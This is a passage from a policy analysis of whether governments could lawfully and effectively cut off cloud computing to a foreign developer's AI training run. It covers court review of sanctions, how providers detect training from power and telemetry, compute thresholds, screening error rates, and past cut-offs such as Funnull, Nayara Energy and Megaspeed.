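All of this assumes somebody can bring the case. A foreign company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights under the 2020 ruling. The WeChat plaintiffs were Americans who already used the app, but a model that doesn't exist yet has no users. An American hospital that had signed up to test Ardósia's model might have a claim, although in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court required listeners to show a concrete link to a particular speaker. A ban that comes early enough may therefore leave few people able to contest it.

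### How European courts check the evidence

European courts do not review American orders, so they couldn't restore Ardósia's access to its chips. But they have examined the quality of the evidence behind sanctions listings more closely than American courts have, and a foreign customer doesn't need ties to Europe to sue there.

The main case concerns Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the European Union froze in 2001 because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis". If the listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must show that at least one of them is well founded and enough on its own to support the listing. The authority may keep evidence secret, but the judges can examine it, decide whether the secrecy is justified, and give the evidence less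 weight if the person had no chance to answer it. In Kadi's case most of the reasons were specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had no evidence to support them when he denied them.

The Iranian company Fulmen has challenged sanctions listings in both the EU and the US. The EU had listed it over alleged work at a nuclear site, relying on confidential sources that it would not show to the judges. The EU's General Court annulled the listing, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013. Fulmen then sued to get off the American list, but a US judge dismissed the case in 2020. The law firm Willkie (2020) reports that Fulmen could not bring constitutional claims because it was a non-resident foreigner.

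Since 2019, the EU has had a separate sanctions system for cyberattacks. It can freeze the assets of people who are responsible for, attempt or support attacks from outside the EU that have a significant effect. The Kadi standard applies to these listings too, though the leading judgments all concern other kinds of sanctions. The system covers nothing earlier than an attempted attack, and training a general flaw-finding model would not ordinarily count as one. An EU listing of Ardósia would therefore probably fail before the judges considered the quality of the evidence.

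If the EU did create a power to stop training runs, its courts could check the facts behind a forecast, such as whether Ardósia's servers were insecure, but they would probably leave officials some discretion over the forecast itself. Ardósia could also ask why officials had stopped its run and allowed a competitor's. A similar objection helped Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, in a British case. In 2009 the UK Treasury barred financial firms from dealing with the bank because of the risk that it would help Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013, partly because the bank had no chance to respond beforehand and partly because the Treasury hadn't justified singling it out when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk.

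European review's weakness is that it is slow. Kadi won his final judgment in 2013, a year after the UN removed him from its list and nearly twelve years after the EU froze his assets. Ardósia's training run would take about three months, so a judgment that slow would come years after the run was due to finish.

### Which safeguards would help

The most obvious safeguard is a stated standard of proof, but its effect depends on what officials have to prove. If they had to show that misuse was more likely than not, a 4% risk would never qualify, however large the possible harm. If they needed only "reasonable grounds" for concern, nearly any capable model would qualify. It would be better to apply the standard to present facts. Officials might need clear and convincing evidence that the training run is above a set size, that an earlier version of the model passed specified hacking tests, and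 that Ardósia can't protect the finished model from theft. Ardósia could dispute each of these claims. Somebody would still have to decide whether those facts justify stopping a run and whether the tests are reliable enough.

A short suspension would pause the training run while officials hear Ardósia's reply. The provider could save the partly trained model and restart from that point. If officials found nothing, the government could agree to repay Ardósia for the idle chips. But a temporary measure can continue by default. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated the charity's suspected links to terrorism. The freeze was still in place in August 2009, when a judge ruled that it violated the charity's constitutional rights. A suspension should therefore end automatically unless officials make a further decision.

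The problem of secret evidence is partly solved. Courts commonly expect the government to provide an unclassified summary, but two former Afghan officials who sued over sanctions didn't get one because their case was moving so quickly, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Says Former Afghan Officials Not Likely to Succeed* (2024). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Challenge to OFAC Blocking Order* describes a later KindHearts ruling, in which the judge held that if the government can't provide a summary, it must let the charity's lawyer see the classified material under a protective order. A summary works well for a claim like "Ardósia met a known hacker in Madrid on 4 May", which Ardósia can check. It doesn't help much if it says only that hostile groups are likely to want the model. A lawyer who has seen the classified material usually can't ask the client about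 it.

Independent review would have to cover whether the threat is real, a question American judges have declined to answer. Congress could assign this to a panel of judges and engineers with security clearances. The panel could ask officials why they put the chance of an attacker getting the model at 20% and not 2%, and might catch a careless estimate. But it would need to decide within days to be useful during a three-month training run. Congress would also have to open the panel to foreign customers without American ties, because the Constitution probably doesn't guarantee them a review.

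The 2024 draft's 365-day limit on bans is about four times as long as Ardósia's run, so a ban lasting that long would end the project. Treasury lets people on its sanctions list ask for removal as often as they like, but a customer cut off because of a forecast has no changed behaviour to report. A 30-day limit would be more useful, especially if officials had to present new facts to renew the ban. They should also have to lift it once anyone can download an equally capable model, because stopping Ardósia would then achieve very little.

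Conditions short of closure would probably help Ardósia most. Commerce could let the run continue if Ardósia kept the model on secured machines in Virginia, allowed outside experts to test it before release, and at first supplied it only to vetted security teams. Ardósia would then have rules to follow and could get the restriction lifted by passing the tests. If it broke a condition, officials could act on something that had already happened, and both sides could present evidence about it. Officials would still have to trust Ardósia not to make a secret copy. And if Ardósia's business depended on publishing the model for anyone to download, requiring it to keep the model in Virginia would amount to a ban.

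## Can a dangerous training run be recognised in advance?

Before officials can stop Ardósia Labs, the Lisbon start-up with the flaw-finding model, they have to pick out its training run from the thousands of jobs in a data centre. A provider can work out fairly accurately how much computing a customer uses, and recent experiments suggest it can usually tell training from other work. But none of those experiments tried to separate dangerous training from harmless training, which officials would have to do to restrict a run in advance.

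### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues treat verifying identity, classifying work and counting computation as separate tasks for a provider. The provider can do much of this without opening a customer's files. Even if Ardósia encrypts its data, the provider knows its name, payments and number of chips, and can see how long the chips run, how much electricity they use, how much data enters and leaves them, and which internet addresses they contact.

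These records are enough for a rough estimate of the run's size:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

$C$ is the total number of operations, $n$ the number of chips, $p$ each chip's peak speed, $t$ the time in seconds and $u$ the utilisation, the share of peak speed the job achieves. Ardósia's 8,000 H100s can each perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Over 90 days they can't exceed $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and at 40% utilisation they would perform about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

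The provider has to guess the utilisation and perhaps the number format. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which would double both figures. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that developers have trained large language models in 8-bit formats. They doubt that the number format reliably distinguishes training from inference (the use of a finished model).

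The records don't show what Ardósia wants the model for, what data it is training on or what the model will be able to do. A translation model and a flaw-finding model could use the same chips and amount of electricity for 90 days. The provider can ask Ardósia which kind it is training, but can't easily check the answer from outside.

### Telling training from other work

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed the reliable classification of computing work as an open research question. Researchers have made progress since then, mostly because training has a different physical pattern from inference. During inference, a model makes one forward pass through its parameters for each new token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters.

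Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this pattern in nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each case, to tell training from other work. It needed only a few seconds of readings and was 98.2% accurate, recognising 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work.

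These tests used at most eight chips at a time. Accuracy fell on unfamiliar hardware, though it usually stayed above 90% when the change was from one kind of data-centre chip to another. Deliberate disguise lowered accuracy more, and in the worst case the program recognised fewer than half of the training runs.

A provider that controls the host machine can collect these readings itself. A government that doesn't trust the provider may not be able to rely on them, because whoever controls the software could forge them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took readings without relying on the software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From 930 five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before.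 Some attempts at disguise again reduced detection, but slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried a single meter on a data centre's power supply. In large training runs, thousands of chips typically compute together and then exchange results, which makes the building's power use rise and fall about once a second. Their method follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. With five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

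That result comes from simulated power data, and detection was easier in the simulation than it would be in an ordinary cloud building. One job accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power. A cloud provider may have hundreds of customers behind the same meter and would still need to identify which one caused the alarm. The meter also detects a repeating schedule, not training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. A 1% false-alarm rate every five minutes would give about three false alarms a day. For day-long monitoring, the study used a much stricter limit of 0.1% per run.

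Measurements from working data centres support the basic idea. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard, Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, against 21% for inference, because training servers peak together. Training also keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). After a week or two, a provider could therefore make a good guess about whether Ardósia's 8,000 chips were training a model, without any special program.

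All these methods work only once the job is running. For a 90-day run this is a small drawback, since a few minutes of training produce nothing worth stealing. If officials want to refuse the account altogether, they can judge only by the contract, the number of chips and whatever Ardósia tells them.

### How the 2026 threshold compares with the 2023 one

The 2026 remote access rule sets a limit on speed (12,000,000 TPP), while the 2023 AI order used a total ($10^{26}$ operations). They are comparable once we assume a type of chip and a length of run. At 40% utilisation, the 758 H100s that just exceed the 2026 threshold perform

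$$758 \times 0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{17}$$

operations a second. They would take about 10.6 years to reach $10^{26}$. In 90 days they would reach $2.3 \times 10^{24}$, about one forty-third of the 2023 figure.

The table repeats the calculation for other customers. It includes Llama 3 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, for scale. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s to train it. The totals are for a hypothetical 90-day run, not Meta's actual one.

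| H100 chips | Example | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | Just above the 2026 threshold | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 10.6 years |
| 2,000 | Northgate Translation | $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 4 years |
| 8,000 | Ardósia Labs | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1 year |
| 16,000 | Number used for Llama 3 405B | $4.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 6 months |
| 32,500 | Enough to reach the 2023 figure in 90 days | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 90 days |

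The 2026 threshold would be a poor test of danger if officials applied it to every customer. It covers training runs far smaller than those used to build the leading models. It also counts computing power regardless of how the customer uses it, so a company that only runs a finished chatbot can exceed it. These problems matter less for a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' computing power in general.

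The 2023 figure has the opposite problem, since even a 90-day run on 16,000 chips would perform only about half of $10^{26}$ operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put frontier models at about $10^{25}$ operations at the time and warned that models at that level might already have dangerous capabilities. It called a threshold of $10^{24}$ the most cautious choice, but one that could burden developers unnecessarily.

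### How well size predicts danger

More training computation does tend to produce a more capable model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the relationship as

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $C_m$ is a model's estimated capability (not the total $C$ in the earlier formula) and $F_m$ is the computation used to train it. The slope $k$ comes from comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The term $b$ reflects how good the recipe is and rises as developers find better methods.

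A fixed threshold goes out of date because $b$ rises. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of capability every year. A model that once took $10^{26}$ operations would take $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ two years later, which is about what Ardósia can do in 90 days. After roughly five and a half years, 758 H100s could train it in 90 days. The true rate may be faster or slower, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold.

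Distillation further weakens the link between training computation and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model to copy the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the computation someone else used to train the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the teacher's prediction error is the main influence on the student's, and that a good choice of method can reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Distillation doesn't always save computation, but when it does, a provider that counts only the student's training will underestimate the capability of the customer's model. The *Rosetta Stone* analysis left distilled models out of its main dataset to isolate the relationship between computation and capability for frontier models, so its formula is not a reliable guide to the capabilities of small distilled models.

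Fine-tuning an existing model raises the same difficulty. Ardósia could download a publicly available model and train it for a comparatively short time on software flaws. Even a good estimate of the fine-tuned model's general capability might be a poor guide to its hacking skill.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Distillation and better methods threaten both conditions. But distillation still requires someone to train the original model, so a threshold might delay the first model with a dangerous skill even if it did little about later copies. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests using computation to make an initial choice of models for closer evaluation. That seems about right, and it is a much weaker use of computation than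 stopping a run because it is large.

### Ten dangerous customers among 10,000

Suppose providers screen 10,000 accounts, and 10 of them are being used to train models that will cause serious harm. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These rates are invented, and the 90% is probably too high, since none of the experiments above measured how accurately dangerous training can be spotted.

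The screen correctly flags 9 accounts. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 500. The chance that a flagged account is dangerous is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 499.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

An official who closed every flagged account would close about 55 harmless accounts for each dangerous one, and would still miss one dangerous customer. Improving the screen to catch all 10 dangerous customers would barely help, because it would still flag 500 harmless accounts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would help far more, leaving 9 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones.

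The same arithmetic applies to the published accuracy figures. When Rahman and Tajdari's program labelled a run as training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training. Their 3.06% false-alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging about 306 of the 9,990 harmless accounts, and identifying training is much easier than identifying dangerous training.

Officials could make a larger share of the flags correct by screening only the biggest customers. Suppose 100 accounts are large enough to qualify, including 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. With the original error rates, the screen would produce about 4.5 correct flags and 4.75 wrong ones on average. The other five dangerous customers would not be screened. Somebody who worries mainly about the very largest models could accept this, but it's a poor trade-off for anyone who worries about small specialised ones.

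### What a second review would have to achieve

The 5% screen might still be useful if it were used only to choose which accounts to investigate. For at least half of the cut-offs to be correct, a second review would have to clear more than 98% of the 500 harmless accounts while still flagging all nine dangerous ones. For nine in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one harmless account. If the review missed 10% of the dangerous accounts it examined, the two stages together would catch about 8 of the original 10.

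The review would need evidence beyond chips, hours and power. The harmless accounts had already looked suspicious on those measures, so checking the same measures again would probably repeat the screen's mistakes.

One option is to have customers declare their work and then check the declaration. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU while it did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training, and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A customer that was only running a finished model could clear itself fairly quickly this way.

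The method isn't ready to use across a large data centre. If 8,000 chips each independently produced false alarms at that rate, a reviewer would get about 900 an hour, so the system would have to combine readings from many chips. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a bad recording could make the check miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

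More importantly, Ardósia says openly that it is training a model, so the reviewer would learn nothing new by checking that declaration. They would need to see Ardósia's training data, hacking-test results and evidence of its security. Testing saved copies of the model during the run would replace part of the forecast with a measurement, although a weak result in the fourth week doesn't rule out a strong one in the twelfth.

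If each review took two working days, the 509 flagged accounts would occupy about five people for a year. Putting the accounts on hold during review would cost much more. If the 500 harmless customers rented an average of 100 chips each, at $2 per chip per hour, a ten-day hold would leave about $24 million of computing idle.

### Customers that use several providers

A provider can count only the computing it supplies. Customers can hide behind intermediaries or divide their work among providers, in which case no single provider sees the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing the work to splitting up financial transactions to avoid anti-money-laundering rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that divided work will be difficult to detect unless providers share information, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain.

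Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than a thousandth of $10^{26}$, so these runs are only weak evidence that anyone could train a leading model this way. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

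To help detect training runs divided among providers, each provider could report its large customers' identities and computing use to one office, which would add up the totals. The reports to government in Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme could supply some of this information. Rahman and Tajdari discuss a 2025 proposal by Seferis and Fist for detecting divided runs, and point out that it works only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips. *The Closing Window* adds that internet service providers could look for unusual data transfers, or governments could monitor smaller clusters, though this would be more intrusive.

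The 2026 rule requires chip sellers to obtain a data centre's customer checks, and it counts linked data centres together. It does not set up an office to add up one customer's rentals from unrelated providers. Such an office would depend on good ownership checks. If a customer rented through two companies and neither provider found the common owner, the office would record two modest customers instead of one large one.

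## What past cut-offs achieved and what they cost

No government seems to have publicly stopped a foreign customer's training run because of what the model might later do, so there is no direct evidence of what would happen if officials cut off Ardósia Labs, the Lisbon start-up with the flaw-finding model. But governments and companies have cut off other customers, and those cases give some idea of whether the target loses access, how long the loss lasts and who else is harmed. The record probably overstates the problems, because disputed suspensions tend to get more news coverage than quiet ones that work.

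### Funnull and the fake investment sites

On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury put the Philippines-based company Funnull Technology and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on its blocking list under the cyber emergency. Treasury alleged that Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and resold them to people who ran fake cryptocurrency investment sites. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million, averaging over $150,000 each, which would mean roughly 1,300 people.

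Funnull is the closest real counterpart to Delmar Hosting, the invented reseller behind three ransomware campaigns, although most of the harm alleged in Funnull's case was fraud. Treasury also alleged that Funnull bought a collection of code used by many legitimate websites and altered it to send their visitors to scam and gambling sites. Altering the code would fit the 2021 order's definition of malicious activity better than running a fake investment site does.

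Cloud companies had been closing Funnull's accounts for some time. In January 2025 the security firm Silent Push counted more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull had rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. The two companies had taken down nearly all of them, but Funnull obtained new ones every few weeks. Amazon said the accounts were fraudulent and their bills went unpaid.

Treasury's listing required every American company to stop dealing with Funnull at once, but it couldn't help a provider recognise a customer who signed up under a false name. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in July 2025 that Liu still had accounts at Facebook, GitHub, PayPal and X. This suggests that large companies can be slow to find even a listed person, though it doesn't show that Funnull kept its servers.

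The FBI may have helped more by publishing technical details that linked over 332,000 website addresses to Funnull, since providers could search for those whatever name the customer used. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of the scam sites, so it's hard to say how much the sanctions reduced the fraud. There is little public evidence of harm to bystanders, although any legitimate website that relied on Funnull would have been at risk.

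### Cloud and software limits on Russia

The American and European limits on Russia apply to a whole jurisdiction and were imposed because of the invasion of Ukraine, not hacking. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Existing suppliers had until 20 March 2024 to stop. From 12 September 2024, the US Treasury banned providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy, or with support and cloud services for similar kinds of software.

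Neither of these bans covered every rented server. The EU came closer to covering AI training in October 2025, when its nineteenth sanctions package restricted high-performance computing and AI services for Russian customers.

Some companies had acted long before the law required it. In March 2022 Amazon's cloud business stopped accepting new customers from Russia and Belarus, and Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia. In March 2024 Softline, a Russian software distributor, told customers that Microsoft would close their cloud products on the 20th, then said the closure had been delayed until the end of the month.

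How much a Russian company lost depended on where its software ran. A factory could keep using a design program installed on its own computers, lawfully or not, but without updates. A company whose payroll ran in Microsoft's cloud had to find a replacement, which Russian suppliers were keen to sell. The Russian consultancy iKS-Consulting estimated that the domestic cloud market grew by about a third in 2023. Many customers therefore lost a particular service permanently but still had access to computing.

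The limits also applied to a bakery chain on much the same terms as to an arms factory. Treasury made some exceptions, including for Russian subsidiaries that Americans owned or controlled and for ordinary internet communications, which journalists and opposition groups need. But a foreign supplier that leaves Russia altogether doesn't have to consider those exceptions.

The Russian case is good evidence that a jurisdiction-wide cut-off can last for years. The effect of the cloud limits themselves is hard to isolate, because Russian companies were also losing access to chips, banks and Western suppliers.

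### Nayara Energy's eight days without email

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat. The EU put Nayara on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging services.

No Indian or American sanction required this. Microsoft was presumably worried about its European subsidiaries, which have to obey EU law. Nayara said Microsoft had acted unilaterally and cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for. Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian company, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the services going, and restored them by 30 July, before the court ruled.

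Nayara lost access for about eight days. The refinery kept running, but at a reduced rate because some shipowners and buyers were also avoiding the company. The suspension probably did little to advance the EU's aim of cutting Russia's oil income. Indian officials and companies could also see that a foreign supplier might switch off a major refiner's email over a law that didn't apply in India.

The quick reversal is better evidence of the pressure on Microsoft than of the strength of a government power. It was doubtful that the law required Microsoft to cut off the account, and the company had a large market in India and a court date. An American provider under a direct order from the Secretary of Commerce could not restore an account just because the customer had sued.

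### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals, and the Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

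Many later accounts said Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft denied this, and its president, Brad Smith, said in June that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements are consistent with the report that Khan lost his account. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court took the final step, or who first suggested it.

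Khan quickly got another account, so losing this one may have inconvenienced him more than it stopped him. The Associated Press described much wider damage to the court's work, but that damage had several causes. Khan's British bank accounts were blocked, and American staff risked prosecution if they helped him. He also went on leave in May during an inquiry into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denies, so his later absence doesn't show how much the sanctions affected his work.

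The case does show that cutting off one person can frighten a whole organisation. The court's other staff kept their Microsoft accounts but had to consider whether they might lose them too.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia

Funnull needed cheap internet addresses, and Khan needed an inbox. Chinese AI developers need thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to replace.

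The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's total computing capacity by the end of the year, and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of the overseas capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. The region would therefore supply about 18% of China's total. IAPS's estimate that renting could add 60% counts only advanced AI computing, so it isn't directly comparable with these shares.

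Malaysia has gained the most from this demand. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, as The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports.

It is less clear how much of this serves Chinese AI. Industry and government sources told the newspaper that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, the state with the most data centres. But a source familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said TikTok accounted for less than 40% of its bookings and used ordinary processors, which the 2026 remote access rule does not restrict. The sources are unnamed, and the two figures measure different things. A forecast that counts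 every Chinese tenant as an AI developer will overstate how much computing capacity the rule can cut off.

### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, the Singapore company on Nvidia's "no sell" list, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. It and its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

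The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, its agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore said it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and perhaps onward. Malaysia said it was looking into whether anyone had re-exported chips.

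BIS filed a rule on 23 November 2026 adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse them licences. It cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say that any diversion occurred.

That makes the listing partly a forecast, and so one of the closer precedents for acting against Ardósia. But BIS, which had investigated for more than two years, was forecasting that restricted chips would reach unauthorised users, not what a model might be able to do. One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and said it had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

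The listing came about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Commerce for being late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, trade relations delayed the government's cut-off.

An Entity List designation restricts a company's access to new American goods but doesn't take away the chips it already has. Malaysia's trade ministry then went further and had data-centre operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times. If operators comply, Megaspeed could lose the use of machines it already has in Malaysia. By early December, no court had publicly found that Megaspeed broke the law.

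### What changed after 19 November

It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose under the 2026 rule. Existing customers may not have lost any yet, because the 90-day licence period runs until 17 February 2027.

The supply of new chips changed much faster. Besides halting server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, Nvidia began asking smaller cloud companies for customer lists before allocating chips, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Sellers have reportedly warned that they would not supply companies that have any Chinese tenants, which would restrict supply further if they followed through. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) also traces these warnings to two unnamed CNBC sources.

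Meanwhile, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips came up for resale. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jack Duhamel, president of the online marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the surge directly to the rule, and that two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. This is the best early sign that the rule is diverting computing power away from Chinese customers. However, Duhamel may also want to advertise a surge in sales, and nobody has reported who bought the chips.

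Rental prices are weaker evidence. An index from the company Liquid Compute showed the price of a B300 falling about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 about a month later, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The first of those prices was recorded before the rule existed. By 7 November, TechRadar had also reported Nvidia's own limit on Chinese business, so some operators may already have been looking for other tenants.

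If the rule lowered prices, it helped customers it doesn't restrict. A customer renting 8,000 B300s for 90 days would save about $9 million at the lower price. That customer could be Ardósia, whose model may be a cause for concern.

#### Signs of evasion

Chinese companies had been trying several ways to get access to the chips before the rule. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, of using Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* cites a CNBC report of 5 November that Moonshot had also tried to get access through data centres in Europe. The rule's limits on remote access apply in Europe too, but the extra licence requirement for chips bound for Malaysia or Thailand does not.

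B300 servers were also still on sale in Shenzhen's grey market after the rule took effect, and one vendor there said Russians and Iranians bought Nvidia chips from him too. A data centre operator that can't find lawful tenants for its chips might sell them to a vendor like him. The rule would then have turned a renter into an owner, whom a provider can no longer cut off. There is no public evidence that this has happened to the surplus B300s, and most of the reported effort has gone into finding American customers.

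#### Licences, loans and other people's projects

No public count of licence applications, approvals or refusals had appeared by early December. During the 90 days, an executive at a cloud provider complained that "no one knows how to apply for this licence", according to CNA. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, was also asking Washington what the licensing requirements covered. Some operators may drop Chinese customers because they can't work out the procedure, and BIS would then have cut those customers off without refusing any licences.

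Banks reacted before BIS had decided any known case. CNA reports that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to supply ByteDance, lost about $500 million in credit when some of its lenders pulled back, and that ByteDance might abandon the deal. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had put new deals on hold. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings were down 19% at their lowest point in trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

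Some of the customers at risk are American. Firmus Grid, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, is planning two Malaysian data centres to support OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) warns that a long halt in shipments could delay such projects.

Forecasts of the damage differ widely. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity operators had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. The manager added that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, so some of that capacity may have been speculative. Lee Ting Han, a member of Johor's state government, expected delays but not widespread cancellations.

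#### How China, Malaysia and Singapore responded

Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised unspecified "necessary measures". Malaysia's Johari, by contrast, said operators that weren't prepared to comply with American rules should not operate in Malaysia. Singapore's reported statements were about its investigation of Megaspeed.

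Malaysia may be cooperating without agreeing, because it wants American chips and investment and the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence rules (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The United States has this leverage because the chips are American designs, and it would have much less over a country whose companies rented out Chinese chips.

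### Access, duration and harm compared

| Case | Did the target lose access? | For how long? | Who else was harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnull | Legally, to all American services; in practice, uncertain | No end date, but it had replaced closed accounts within weeks before the listing | Little public evidence |
| Russia | Yes, to many foreign cloud and software products | Years for some products, though many had substitutes | Ordinary businesses and their staff |
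| Nayara Energy | Yes, to email and Teams | About eight days | Indian customers' trust in foreign suppliers |
| Karim Khan | Yes, to one email account | He replaced it quickly; no public date for its return | Court staff who feared they were next |
| Megaspeed and six others | To new American goods; perhaps to hosting in Malaysia | Nvidia's refusal since June 2025; the listing since November 2026 | Possibly Alibaba's subsidiary, if its listing was a mistake |
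| Chinese companies renting at scale | New supply has fallen; existing rentals may continue | Unknown before 17 February 2027 | Data centres, lenders and possibly OpenAI and Meta |

How long a cut-off delays a customer seems to depend mostly on how easily the customer can find a substitute. Internet addresses and email accounts are much easier to replace than 8,000 advanced chips in one place. An order against Ardósia would therefore probably delay it for longer than the listing delayed Funnull, particularly if other governments cooperated. For the same reason, the order would do more damage if officials were wrong.

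### Whether cut-offs pushed customers to domestic clouds

People who warn that cut-offs drive customers away from American clouds usually cite the Khan and Nayara cases.

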